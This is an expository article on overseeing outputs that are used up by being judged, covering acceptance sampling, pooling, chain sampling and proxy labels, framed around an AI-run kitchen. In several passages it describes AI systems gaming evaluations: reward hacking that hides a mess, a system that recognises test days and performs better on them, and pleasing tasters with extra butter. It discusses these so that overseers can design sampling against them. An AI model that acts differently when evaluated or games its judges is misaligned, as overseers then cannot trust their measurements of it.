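# Overseeing outputs that are used up by being judged: test budgets, sampling and proxies

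## Outputs that are used up by being judged

Nobody can be certain how a meal tastes without eating it, or whether a cartridge works without firing it. Engineers call such a check a destructive test, which leaves nothing to use or test again. Drug tablets, explosive charges and many one-time actions have the same problem. This matters for artificial intelligence because people train and supervise AI systems by judging their outputs, and judging an output of this kind uses it up.

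Suppose an AI system runs a kitchen, where each day it writes five recipes and cooks 100 portions of each. The people responsible for it want to know whether the food is good before it is served, and they want the system's cooking to improve by next month. Both aims require tasting, which uses up portions that could have gone to guests. Tasting ten portions of each recipe leaves 450 to serve. Tasting all 500 would give a complete record of the food's quality but leave nothing to serve.

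The US military faced the same problem with ammunition in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none could have let some fail in battle. The solution was acceptance sampling, which means testing a random sample from a batch and accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the result.

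### The vocabulary

Each portion is a unit, a single output that somebody can test or use. The 100 portions of one recipe, cooked under the same conditions, form a lot, which the staff accept or reject as a whole. Release is the decision to serve guests the portions that nobody tasted.

A true label is the verdict of a taster who has eaten the portion. It is called true because it comes from real use, though tasters still disagree and have off days. A proxy is a cheaper measurement or prediction that stands in for the true label and leaves the portion fit to serve, such as a thermometer reading, a photograph of the plate or a model's guess from the ingredient list. The test budget is the number or value of portions the kitchen can spare for true labels.

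The system chooses what to cook using a policy, a rule that is usually a trained model. In reinforcement learning, designers improve a policy by trial. The system produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The ordinary version assumes a reward for every trial. This is easy to provide in a video game, which already keeps score. A kitchen has no such score, so if the reward is a taster's verdict, tasters would have to eat every portion to reward them all.

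### Expensive evaluation and destructive evaluation

Many evaluations are expensive but leave the output intact. A senior lawyer may need three hours to judge a contract that a model drafted, but the client can still sign it afterwards, and a second lawyer can check the first one's judgment. The bill is for three hours of the lawyer's time, however large the project the contract covers. NIST sensibly lists destructive testing as a reason for sampling separate from inspection that costs too much or takes too long.

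Tasting a portion uses it up, so guests eat only portions that nobody has tasted. The kitchen has to infer the quality of each plate it serves from other plates that were tasted. This is true however much money the kitchen has, whereas a client with enough money can have every contract read.

An output that is used up by being judged also can't be judged a second time, which makes the judge's error harder to measure. Quality engineers normally check a measuring method with a gauge R&R (repeatability and reproducibility) study, in which they measure each of several objects many times and take the spread of the readings on a single object as the method's error. According to *Gauge R&R studies for destructive measurements* (2005), when measuring alters the object, the standard set-up is either impossible or overestimates the error. For example, suppose that portions of one stew differ in quality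 by a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, and that a taster's scoring error, independent of quality, also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Scores of different portions then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), about 1.4 points, and an engineer who treated the portions as one object would attribute all 1.4 points to the taster. The paper offers alternative set-ups that work under certain conditions and still reduce the overestimate when the conditions hold only roughly.

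People disagree widely when they judge food. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 21,000 human evaluations of how closely 215 plant-based foods resembled the meat or dairy they imitate. Agreement between raters was 0.077 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given two products of the same category, the median panelist ranked them in the same order as the panel's average 65% of the time; guessing would give 50%. A single tasting is therefore a weak label, and the usual remedy is to add tasters. The panels behind these data gave each product at least 100 ratings, but a panel of that size would use up the kitchen's entire lot if each taster ate a full portion.

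The cost of a tasting also depends on the value of the food eaten. If a portion sells for $10, ten tastings of each recipe cost $500 a day in lost sales, on top of the tasters' pay. If one recipe contains lobster and sells for $40 a portion, ten tastings of it cost $400 instead of $100, for the same amount of information. Tastings also cost more on average as a kitchen system improves, because more of them use up good food. Tasting a spoiled portion wastes nothing, since it was never worth $10 to anyone.

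Some tasting is closer to the lawyer's end of the range. Thomas and colleagues put the cost of a sensory panel at between $2,100, for 20 people at a university, and $85,000, for an outsourced consumer test. At $105 a taster, the food is unlikely to be the main expense, and no guest is waiting to eat a prototype. For developers who commission such panels, the problem is mostly the expense of evaluation, but they too test only a handful of candidates in each development cycle.

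### Four cases

How much a destructive test hurts depends on what is left once the judge has finished.

**Many near-identical units.** A press makes thousands of nearly identical tablets from one blend of powder. A chemist can crush thirty with little loss and learn about the rest to the extent that they are alike. Bullets and the kitchen's 100 portions of a recipe also belong in this category. The assumption that the units are alike can be wrong. If the chemist takes all thirty tablets from the start of a run, testing them won't reveal a fault that developed at the end.

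**Divisible outputs.** A taster can judge a spoonful of soup and leave the rest. If a 30-litre pot holds 100 portions of 300 millilitres, a 15-millilitre spoonful uses up one two-thousandth of it, and a panel of 100 people tasting a spoonful each uses up five portions. Second opinions are possible again, because two tasters can sample the same pot. This works only if the spoonful resembles the rest of the pot. Stirring ensures that for soup, but it helps less with a stew that has the meat at the bottom, and not at all with a soufflé, which collapses when somebody cuts it.

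**Normal use reveals the quality of some outputs.** Someone who eats an apple learns whether it was sweet, so no apple has to be wasted on testing. Similarly, a waiter who notes which plates come back half full collects true labels without any separate tests. But those labels come too late for the guest who got the bad plate, and they never come for food the kitchen threw away. Learning theorists study this pattern under the name "apple tasting". A restaurant can tolerate an occasional disappointed guest, but a drug factory cannot rely on patients to find its bad drugs.

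**One-shot actions.** Suppose the kitchen system is allowed to order staff to empty a cold store after a power cut. It gives the order once for that stock, and nobody can test it on copies of the cold store first. A supervisor who wants to influence the decision has to judge the order before staff carry it out, using indirect evidence.

Designers have some influence over whether a test uses up a whole output or only part of it. Staff can test soup by tasting a spoonful while it is still in the pot. Once they have ladled it into 100 sealed cartons, each tasting uses up a whole carton.

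### How the question came up in AI oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the general problem, which it called scalable oversight. The paper sorted accidents with learning systems by where things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but the system learns badly, from poor data or with too simple a model. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but doing so often is impractical, so the system extrapolates badly from a few samples.

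"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its real objective is something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether the floor has visible dirt on it. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible mess may cover the mess up. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the designer wanted to measure.

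Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for the problem. The idea comes from an earlier informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors. The agent's performance counts in every episode (one complete attempt at the task), but the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of them. It may see the rewards for a random selection of episodes, or it may request the ones it would learn most from, in which case it has to use requests sparingly.

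The simplest method ignores the episodes without a visible reward, and it learns very slowly. The challenge was to use those episodes too, mainly by finding proxies that predict the reward and learning when they stop predicting it. The cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" gives nearly the same answer as a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is often good enough. The paper argued that such a robot would have no reason to sweep a mess under the rug, since that would only break the link between a useful signal and the real reward. This holds only if the inspector looks under the rug. The paper suggested starting with experiments on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes.

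That was a research proposal, but learning from sparse feedback has since worked in many settings, most of them inside a computer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* addressed the problem for robots, whose reward may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as a user's emotional state. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 4,000 mathematics problems with known answers and 12,000 without, and outperformed training on 45,000 problems with answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the learner request its own labels, choosing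 the problems whose answers seem most worth having, within a budget of 20%.

A kitchen cannot apply these percentages directly, because each tasting scores only one portion and uses it up. Once somebody has supplied the answer to a mathematics problem, it can be used to score every attempt that the model makes at that problem during training. The objectives also differ. The designer of a semi-supervised learner wants a high total reward over all N episodes, including those with a visible reward. If a kitchen makes N portions and uses n for tastings, its goal is a high total over the N − n portions that remain. Labelling takes money or time in both settings, but in the kitchen it also removes portions from the total being maximised.

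Some robotics work faces a problem closer to the kitchen's. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own programs, to control a robot arm at a laboratory bench. Every attempt takes time and consumes materials, and a final measurement can show that a procedure missed its target without showing which step went wrong. To learn more from each attempt, after every step the agent records its account of what happened and checks it against an instrument, such as a balance or a camera. While splitting water between two dishes, it measured liquid still arriving after the pour had stopped, so it stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early. Two runs later it revised the margin to 1.2 grams. The whole series took five runs.

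That setting is still more forgiving than a kitchen. Attempts are scarce, but weighing the water doesn't use it up, so the agent can repeat a doubtful reading. A kitchen also has balances, but it has no instrument that measures flavour the way a balance measures weight.

### Three decisions

Anyone who oversees such a system has to decide how many units to use up in testing, which ones to test, and what to rely on when judging the rest. Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) faced these decisions with real burgers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*. Their model learned from 2,216 human recipes and generated a million new ones, which a computer scored for palatability, environmental impact and nutrition. The palatability score was a proxy for taste, high for popular combinations of ingredients and low for rare ones. The researchers then had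 five of the recipes cooked, and 101 people rated them against a Big Mac in a blind tasting.

The two burgers chosen for deliciousness did as well as the Big Mac or better, with 5.8 against 5.4 for flavour. A bean burger chosen for nutrition did much worse, at 3.8 against 5.3 for overall liking. These results give true labels for five recipes, while the other 999,995 have only the score. Five recipes picked for their merits are weak evidence of how well the score works across the full range.

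The decisions also depend on one another. A good proxy reduces the number of tastings needed, but the kitchen has to use tastings to find out whether the proxy is good, and even many tastings reveal little if they all come from the same corner of the tray. With 25 tastings a day, the kitchen could give five to each of its five recipes. It could also use fifteen on a new dish and ten on the four familiar ones, relying on thermometers and past results to compensate for tasting the familiar dishes less. Concentrating on the new dish makes sense only if the familiar ones still taste as they did last month, and the staff can check that only by eating some of them.

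## Drawing a sample that stands for the untested units

Judging untested units by tested ones depends on exchangeability, which means that any of the units could equally well have been the one tested. Mathematically, units are exchangeable if shuffling them would leave every probability unchanged. Units can be exchangeable even if they differ from one another or are of poor quality.

Suppose the staff taste 19 portions of a stew and serve one more to a guest. If the 20 portions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the guest has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting a portion worse than all those the staff tasted. This holds however much the portions vary, and the staff don't need to know why they vary.

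Random selection guarantees exchangeability within a lot. If the staff draw the 19 portions to taste at random from the day's 100, and the guest's plate comes at random from the rest, the 1 in 20 figure holds even if the cooking was uneven. Tastings from earlier days don't provide this guarantee, because the kitchen may have changed since.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) calculated how much such changes can lower the success rate of conformal prediction. This method uses past errors to put a range around the next prediction, and the range contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. The argument about 19 portions is a simple case of it. On Australian electricity data that drifted over time, the ordinary method's success rate fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. Their upper limit on the loss depends on how much the probabilities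 would shift if each past observation, in turn, changed places with the new one.

For example, suppose the kitchen tasted one portion of stew a day for 19 days and changed its meat supplier before the last five, and that the old and new stews differ by 0.2 in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Each of the 14 old tastings then contributes up to 2 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.36, and the guarantee weakens by up to 14 × 0.36 / 20, or about 25 percentage points, so the guest's risk could be 30% instead of 5%. If the staff ignore the old tastings, they have only five left, and the risk is 1 in 6. As a compromise, Barber and colleagues recommend giving recent observations more weight, with the weights fixed before anyone sees the data. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) similarly shows that,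 for models that train on data as they arrive, the guarantee nearly holds if most of the earlier distributions are close to the current one.

### Forming lots when the model changes

Portions cooked on the same day can also differ systematically. If 90 came from a good oven and ten from one with a broken thermostat, a random sample of the whole lot gives a fair estimate of the average portion but little information about the ten, which may all be raw.

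Quality engineers therefore try to keep such mixtures out of a lot. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) calls for each lot to have a single type, size and composition, and to be made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. The department has withdrawn the standard, but ASTM International (2005) based a civilian one on it. A US military specification for ordnance, in its section *Lot Formation*, requires each lot to come from one manufacturer, one unchanged process and one revision of the drawing. Under that specification, a sample represents only the quantity it came from, and nothing made earlier or later.

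For an AI system, the policy version corresponds to the drawing revision. Suppose developers update the kitchen's policy at two in the afternoon, when it has cooked 60 of the day's 100 portions of curry. The first 60 portions and the remaining 40 are separate lots, even if the recipe is the same on paper, because the new version may simmer the sauce for longer. Two lots need more tastings than one for the same assurance, so postponing the update until the evening saves tastings. A system that learns after every portion is harder to sample, because each portion is its own lot. Its developers can avoid this by collecting the day's feedback and applying it overnight.

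Some updates make no difference to the food. *Lot Formation* allows changes that do not affect safety, performance, interchangeability or storage, but leaves that judgment to the buyer, the government. Likewise, the kitchen's supervisor should decide whether an update is harmless, since the system and its developers have an interest in avoiding extra tests. A new menu font is probably harmless, but a new prompt for the model that writes the cooking instructions may not be.

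The lot also determines how much the staff can learn about the policy. Ten tastings of each of five recipes give 50 scores, but they cover only five of the policy's recipe choices. The staff therefore have only five observations for predicting how good its next recipe will be, and tasting 20 portions of each dish would not add any.

### Choosing the portions

The staff should define the lot before cooking starts and choose portions to taste only after all 100 are on plates. They then number the plates and draw ten numbers from a source of randomness that neither the cooks nor the system can predict. If the system could predict that plate 43 would be tasted, it could put the best meat there. The staff also have to give the tasters whichever plates are drawn, without swapping one that has a collapsed crust for a neater one.

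The Department of Defense also allows inspectors to draw units during production. This can save ingredients, because inspectors who find too many defects can reject what exists so far and have the cause fixed before a new lot begins. But early samples miss later faults, and they give the maker a chance to react. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys rations for the US military, tells inspectors to sample from stationary lots when practical. Andrews and Hammack's (2022) Salmonella testing plan in the *Bacteriological Analytical Manual*, the US Food and Drug Administration's laboratory handbook, excludes samples from the production line because they do not necessarily represent the whole lot. In a kitchen, tasters should eat when the guests do, because a stew tasted at six may be better than the same stew served at nine.

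The staff can draw the sample in several ways. In simple random sampling, every set of ten portions is equally likely to be chosen. In stratified sampling, the staff divide the lot into parts that might differ, such as trays, and draw at random within each part. The Department of Defense recommends drawing from each part in proportion to its size; if the staff use other proportions, they have to weight the scores to compensate. In systematic sampling, the staff pick one of the first ten portions at random and then take every tenth portion after it.

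Suppose the 100 portions sit on ten trays of ten, in cooking order, and a fault has spoiled ten portions. Either the whole last tray went into a faulty oven, or a hot spot burned the tenth portion on every tray. The table gives the chance that ten tastings miss all the spoiled portions.

| Method | Last tray spoiled | Tenth position on every tray spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 33% | 33% |
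| One random portion from each tray | 0% | 35% |
| Every tenth portion from a random start | 0% | 90% |

Stratifying by tray is the best choice here. It always catches the bad tray and does almost as well as simple random sampling against the hot spot. Systematic sampling is quick and spreads the tastings evenly, but it fails badly when a fault repeats at the same interval as the sample. Nine starting points in ten miss every burned portion, and the tenth makes the whole lot look burned. Anyone who sees the first two plates go to the tasters can also work out which others will be sampled.

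### Pooling several units in one test

Pooling means mixing material from several units and testing the mixture once. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed it for the blood tests that the US authorities were using to find recruits with syphilis. The laboratory mixes blood from n men. A negative result clears all of them. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each man's blood separately. If a proportion p of the men are infected, a pool is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number of tests per man is

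1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At an infection rate of 1%, the best pool size is 11. For 1,100 men, the laboratory runs 100 pooled tests. On average, about 10.5 pools test positive, and testing their members individually takes about 115 more tests. The total is around 215 tests instead of 1,100. The saving shrinks as the infection becomes more common. At 15%, the best pools contain three men and save 28% of the tests, and at 30% the saving is only 1%.

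Pooled testing suits blood because one sample is enough for both the pooled test and the retest. It doesn't suit soufflés, because testing a pool of 11 uses up all 11, leaving none to retest after a positive result or to serve after a negative one.

Pooling can still help judge the lot as a whole. In the plan Andrews and Hammack describe, inspectors take units at random and the laboratory mixes 25 grams from each of fifteen into a 375-gram composite. If any composite tests positive and the control is clean, the whole lot fails, so nobody has to find the contaminated unit. For ready-to-eat food meant for infants, the elderly or the sick, the plan requires 60 units, which the laboratory can cover with four tests instead of 60. Both methods use 1.5 kilograms of food. Pooling saves laboratory work, which was the scarce resource in Dorfman's problem, but it saves food only if the laboratory can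 take a small piece from each unit and leave the rest fit to serve.

Dilution is the other obstacle. Dorfman could ignore it because syphilis tests were sensitive enough to work on very dilute samples. Salmonella laboratories first put the composite in a broth where the bacteria multiply. Santos, Pestana and Martins, in *Extensions of Dorfman's Theory*, reworked the economics for tests that sometimes give wrong results, including errors caused by dilution. A taster would make many such errors. If ten portions contain 1% salt and an eleventh contains 3%, the mixture contains about 1.2%, and the taster could easily miss the bad portion. Mixing also destroys texture and presentation, which the taster is supposed to judge too.

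For quantities that average out in a mixture, Dorfman suggested a stricter threshold. The units in a pool of n are retested whenever the pool exceeds 1/n of the maximum allowed in a single unit. One unit above the maximum puts the pool over this threshold, so no bad unit passes. Suppose a kitchen allows at most 10 milligrams of peanut per kilogram and pools five portions at a time. It would retest any pool above 2 milligrams per kilogram, which should be rare if most portions contain no peanut. The rule is useless for salt, because with a limit of 2% and pools of 11, every properly seasoned pool would exceed the 0.18% threshold.

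### Separating the taster's error from the food

Nobody can score an eaten portion twice, so engineers measure a taster's error with near-identical units instead of repeat measurements. MoreSteam's *How to Conduct an MSA When the Part is Destroyed During Measurement* describes a study in which three appraisers divide six parts from each lot, all made close together. The analysis treats the parts that one appraiser tests from one lot as repeat measurements of a single part. Statisticians call this a nested design because only one appraiser tests each part.

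The kitchen could ladle six portions in a row from each of ten batches of stew and give each of three tasters two portions from every batch. It could then see from the scores how much the batches differ and whether one taster is harsher than the others. The remaining variation would be the difference between the two scores that the same taster gives to the same batch.

Suppose this remaining variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1.25. It is the sum of the variance from the taster's error and the variance from any real differences between neighbouring portions. If the portions are identical, the taster's error has a standard deviation of √1.25, about 1.1 points. If neighbouring portions differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, the taster's error is only √(1.25 − 1), or 0.5 points. The study cannot distinguish these cases, and tasting more batches would only make the estimate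 of the sum more precise. Minitab's *What are destructive tests?* therefore requires the parts in a batch to be similar enough to count as the same part in such studies.

Minitab also covers studies in which only one operator measures each batch. In the kitchen, having only one taster per batch would make it hard to tell a harsh taster from a poor batch, unless each taster received many randomly assigned batches.

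The best remedy is to make the units more alike. Sigma Science's *Destructive Tests* (2012) recommends splitting a sample where possible, and otherwise using units made one after another. Soup can be split. If a taster scores two spoonfuls from one well-stirred bowl under different code numbers, nearly all of the difference between the scores is the taster's error. The staff could use this estimate of error for soufflés too, if they assume that people judge soufflés as consistently as soup.

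### Makers that recognise a test

A sample is misleading if the maker specially prepares the units to be tested. The Japanese carmaker Daihatsu (2023) admitted that it had improperly modified door linings for side-collision tests of models that had sold 88,123 cars. Daihatsu said that these models met the regulations when it retested them with the proper parts, but the cars in the original tests differed from those customers could buy. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that some airbag tests had used a different control unit from the one in mass-produced cars. An inspector can avoid this problem by picking cars at random from finished production.

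Selecting cars at random would not have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because the company had built it into every car of the affected models. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The software relied on the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Although the cars were exchangeable with one another, laboratory drives were not exchangeable with road drives. The EPA therefore told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such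 software, as Fleet Maintenance reported in *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier language models can often recognise that they are being evaluated. If the kitchen staff choose plates only after the food is ready, the system cannot favour the plates that tasters will eat, and has to cook the whole lot well to please them. But if tastings always happen on Tuesdays, it can cook better on Tuesdays. The staff can prevent this by tasting from every lot, or by waiting until the food is on plates to decide at random whether that day is a tasting day. Everything the system sees beforehand, including the orders and the guest list, should look the same on tasting days as on other days.

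Even a random sample cannot reveal a fault that tasters do not notice. If the system has doubled the butter in a sauce to win higher scores, every portion contains the extra butter, and tasters may prefer the sauce that way. A laboratory could detect the extra butter by measuring the fat in a single plate.

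## How many units to test before releasing a batch

A random sample reveals only the faults it contains, so catching a rarer fault takes a larger sample. The simplest rule is a zero-failure plan, in which the inspector tests n units, releases the batch if all of them pass, and rejects it otherwise.

If a process makes a fraction p of its units bad, each tested unit passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That is the consumer's risk, the probability that the plan accepts a lot of this quality. To keep it at or below a chosen level β, the staff need at least

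n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

tests, rounded up. With β at 5%, which people usually describe as 95% confidence, this comes to 59 tests if 5% of units are bad, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. A good approximation at this level is 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which developers send a language model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Seven of the eight prompt sets it reviews have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% rate, but the largest has only 2,100, too few for a 0.1% rate. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Developers can write more prompts, but a kitchen that tasted 299 portions of one recipe would use up all but one of the portions it makes in three days.

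The formula can also be solved for the bad fraction, which could still be as high as 1 − β^(1/n) after n tests without a failure. That limit is 0.57% for 520 clean prompts and 26% for the kitchen's ten tastings.

### Small lots

The binomial formula above describes a process that could go on making units for ever. For a single lot of N units, of which D are bad, each good portion that a taster eats leaves fewer good ones to draw next. The probability that all n tested units pass is then

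C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric distribution. If five of the kitchen's 100 portions are bad, 44 tastings miss all five 5.1% of the time and 45 tastings miss them 4.6% of the time, so the staff need 45 for 95% confidence. The binomial formula would have asked for 59.

Even so, 45 tastings use up nearly half the food. A lot of 1,000 portions with 50 bad ones needs 57 tastings, less than 6%. Testing uses up a larger share of a small lot because the number of tests depends mostly on the bad fraction and only slightly on the size of the lot. If only one portion in the lot of 100 is raw, the staff have to eat 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

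Guests also eat only what the tasters leave. If the tasters eat 45 of 100 portions and leave five bad ones, those five make up 9% of the 55 served. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) points out that the sampling plans for isolated lots in the international standard ISO 2859-2 limit the risk for the whole lot, including units destroyed in testing. The hypergeometric formula can't give the risk for the remainder, because the number of bad units left depends on how many the sample removed.

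The probability that the remaining lot is bad, given a sample with no bad units, differs from the consumer's risk, which is the probability that a bad lot passes. Suppose 95 of every 100 lots have 5% bad units and the other five are perfect. Under a plan with a 5% consumer's risk, about five of the bad lots and all five perfect ones pass, so about half of the lots that pass are bad.

The calculation needs a prior, the probabilities that staff assign before testing. Bernburg and Klauenberg treat every possible number of bad units, from none to the whole lot, as equally likely. In one of their examples, testers destroy 50 units from a lot of 90 and find nothing wrong. If the limit is 2%, one bad unit among the remaining 40 is too many, and the probability of at least one is 40/91, or 44%, compared with a target of 10%.

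For a lot of 100 with the same limit and target, their table has the kitchen taste 90 portions and serve the other ten. With a limit of 5%, their method requires 53 tastings, compared with 37 for a hypergeometric plan with a 10% consumer's risk. These numbers are high partly because the prior is so pessimistic, with half of an untested lot expected to be bad. A kitchen with a good record could reasonably use a less pessimistic prior. In their model, each earlier good unit that the staff accept as evidence saves about one test.

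### Rejecting good lots

A plan that rejects every lot protects guests perfectly, so engineers also check how well a plan separates good lots from bad ones. They draw its operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of accepting a lot against the fraction of bad units in it. The producer's risk is the probability that the plan rejects a lot of a stated good quality. This risk is high for zero-failure plans. If the staff consider 1% bad units good enough, a plan with 59 tests will still reject 45% of lots of that quality.

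The alternative is to allow a few failures and test more units. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through a plan that tests 134 units from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if at most three fail. A zero-failure plan that has about the same chance of accepting a lot with 5% bad units needs 49 tests. The table gives points on the two plans' curves.

| Bad units in the lot | 49 tests, no failures allowed | 134 tests, up to three failures allowed |
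|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% accepted | 100% accepted |
| 1% | 60% | 97% |
| 2% | 36% | 73% |
| 3% | 22% | 41% |
| 5% | 8% | 8% |

If the maker scraps every rejected lot, testing the larger sample can leave more units to use. At 1% bad, the zero-failure plan releases an average of 574 units per lot, because it scraps two lots in five, while the plan with 134 tests releases 837. At 0.1% bad, the zero-failure plan releases more, 904 units compared with 866. The better plan depends on how good the lots usually are and on what a rejected lot costs.

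*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar numbers for a learned policy controlling a simulated robot. To show with 90% confidence that the policy fails in at most 5% of episodes, testers need 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. They have to choose one of these plans in advance. If they instead pass the policy after 45 episodes with no failures, but extend the test to 77 when they see one, a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 14.5% chance of passing, compared with about 10% under either plan alone. The limits in sequential tests account for checking the results more than once.

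Judges sometimes fail good units, which is another reason to allow some failures. If a taster wrongly condemns 2% of good portions, a plan with 59 tastings and no failures allowed will reject 70% of perfect lots. If a taster misses one bad portion in five, a lot with 5% bad portions will appear to have 4%, and the required sample rises from 59 tastings to 74.

### The sterility test

Drug makers have faced these limits for decades. To check that a batch of an injectable drug is sterile, a laboratory takes a sample, commonly 20 containers, and uses up their contents testing whether microbes grow.

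If 1% of containers are contaminated, a sample of 20 will all be clean with probability 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the sterility test detects the contamination only 18.2% of the time. It detects 10% contamination 87.8% of the time and 0.1% contamination 2% of the time. Prince's *USP Sterility Test* gives 86.5% for the 10% case. His figures match the approximation e^(−np) for the probability of a clean sample, where n is the number of containers tested and p is the fraction contaminated. This approximation is close when p is small but becomes less accurate as p grows. For a single container from a lot with 10% contamination, his table gives a 9.5% chance of detection instead of the correct 10%.

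The US Food and Drug Administration warns that a lot of 10,000 containers with 0.1% contamination has a 98% chance of passing the sterility test, according to guidance quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* The laboratory would have to destroy 2,588 containers to catch that lot 95% of the time. Even then, it would find only microbes that can grow under the test conditions, a limitation that BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) traces to work from the 1960s.

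Testing twenty containers is enough to catch a gross failure, such as a steriliser that nobody switched on. For rare contamination, manufacturers rely on controlling the process, and they sometimes release drugs on process records alone. Similarly, if all ten of the kitchen's tastings are good, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 25 of the 100 portions are bad, but they can't rule out ten bad ones.

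### Letting earlier lots count

Inspectors can get more from a small sample by combining it with samples from earlier lots. In 1955 Harold Dodge, who had helped develop acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed chain sampling for costly or destructive tests. He wanted to keep a single bad unit from causing a lot to be rejected when the maker's recent record was clean.

In the basic version, the inspectors test n units from each lot. They accept the lot if none fails and reject it if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, they accept the lot only if the samples from the previous i lots had no failures at all. If P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of zero and one failure in a sample of n, the probability of acceptance is

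P₀ + P₁ × P₀ⁱ.

Suppose the kitchen cooks the same stew every day, tastes ten portions from each lot and checks the results from the previous four lots. The second and third columns below assume that the fraction of bad portions stays the same every day. The last column assumes that quality changes suddenly after four clean samples, so the new lot passes with zero or one failure.

| Bad portions | Ten tastings, no failures allowed | Chain sampling, steady quality | Chain sampling, first lot after a sudden change |
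|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% accepted | 97% accepted | over 99% accepted |
| 5% | 60% | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 35% | 35% | 74% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% | 38% |

When quality is steady, chain sampling cuts the rejection of good lots from 10% to 3% without extra tastings and protects almost as well against seriously bad ones. But if quality drops suddenly, the good results from earlier lots make the first bad lot more likely to pass. If 10% of that lot is bad, its chance of reaching the guests doubles.

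The US Army used chain sampling for test firings of missiles. *Chain Sampling* (Hopkins, Nutt and Heathcock, 1972) describes plans that add up the failures over the last few lots and compare the total with a limit. After a rejection, the inspectors discard the history and start a new chain. One such plan has nearly the same operating characteristic curve as a conventional plan with twice the sample size. Needing fewer tests per lot also lets inspectors use smaller lots. Where production is slow, for example, they might test half a month's output at a time instead of a whole month's. Each lot is then more uniform, and a rejection affects fewer units.

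Hopkins and colleagues restrict the method to continuing production under nearly constant conditions, with lots arriving in the order they were made, and advise against it for intermittent production and occasional purchases. *Two-Stage Chain Sampling Inspection Plans with Different Sample Sizes* (Stephens and Dodge, 1966) adds larger samples at start-up and after a rejection, in many cases twice the normal number, because bad lots often come in bunches. The kitchen could taste 20 portions from each of the first few lots of a new stew and then drop to ten.

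### Measuring instead of passing or failing

A pass shows that a portion was within the limit but not how close it came. If the staff record the actual measurement, they can learn more from portions that passed. Ten portions that are all just under the salt limit suggest that some of the other 90 are over it.

Engineers call this inspection by variables, as opposed to inspection by attributes, which only counts failures. In *Variables Chain Sampling Plan Based on the Minimum Angle Method*, Suthersan and Balamurali combine it with chain sampling. One of their plans measures 13 units and accepts 95% of lots in which 1% of units exceed the limit, and 7% of lots in which 5% do. The pass-or-fail plan in *Attribute Sampling Plans* needed 134 units to separate good lots from bad about as well. Most of the reduction comes from measuring, since a variables plan without chain sampling needs about 19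 units for comparable risks.

Suppose the salt limit is 2%, a laboratory has to blend a whole portion to measure its salt, and past records show that the salt content of portions of this recipe has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Under the 13-unit plan, the staff accept the lot if the average is at most 1.79% and reject it if the average is above 1.83%. Otherwise, they accept it only if the previous lot averaged 1.79% or less.

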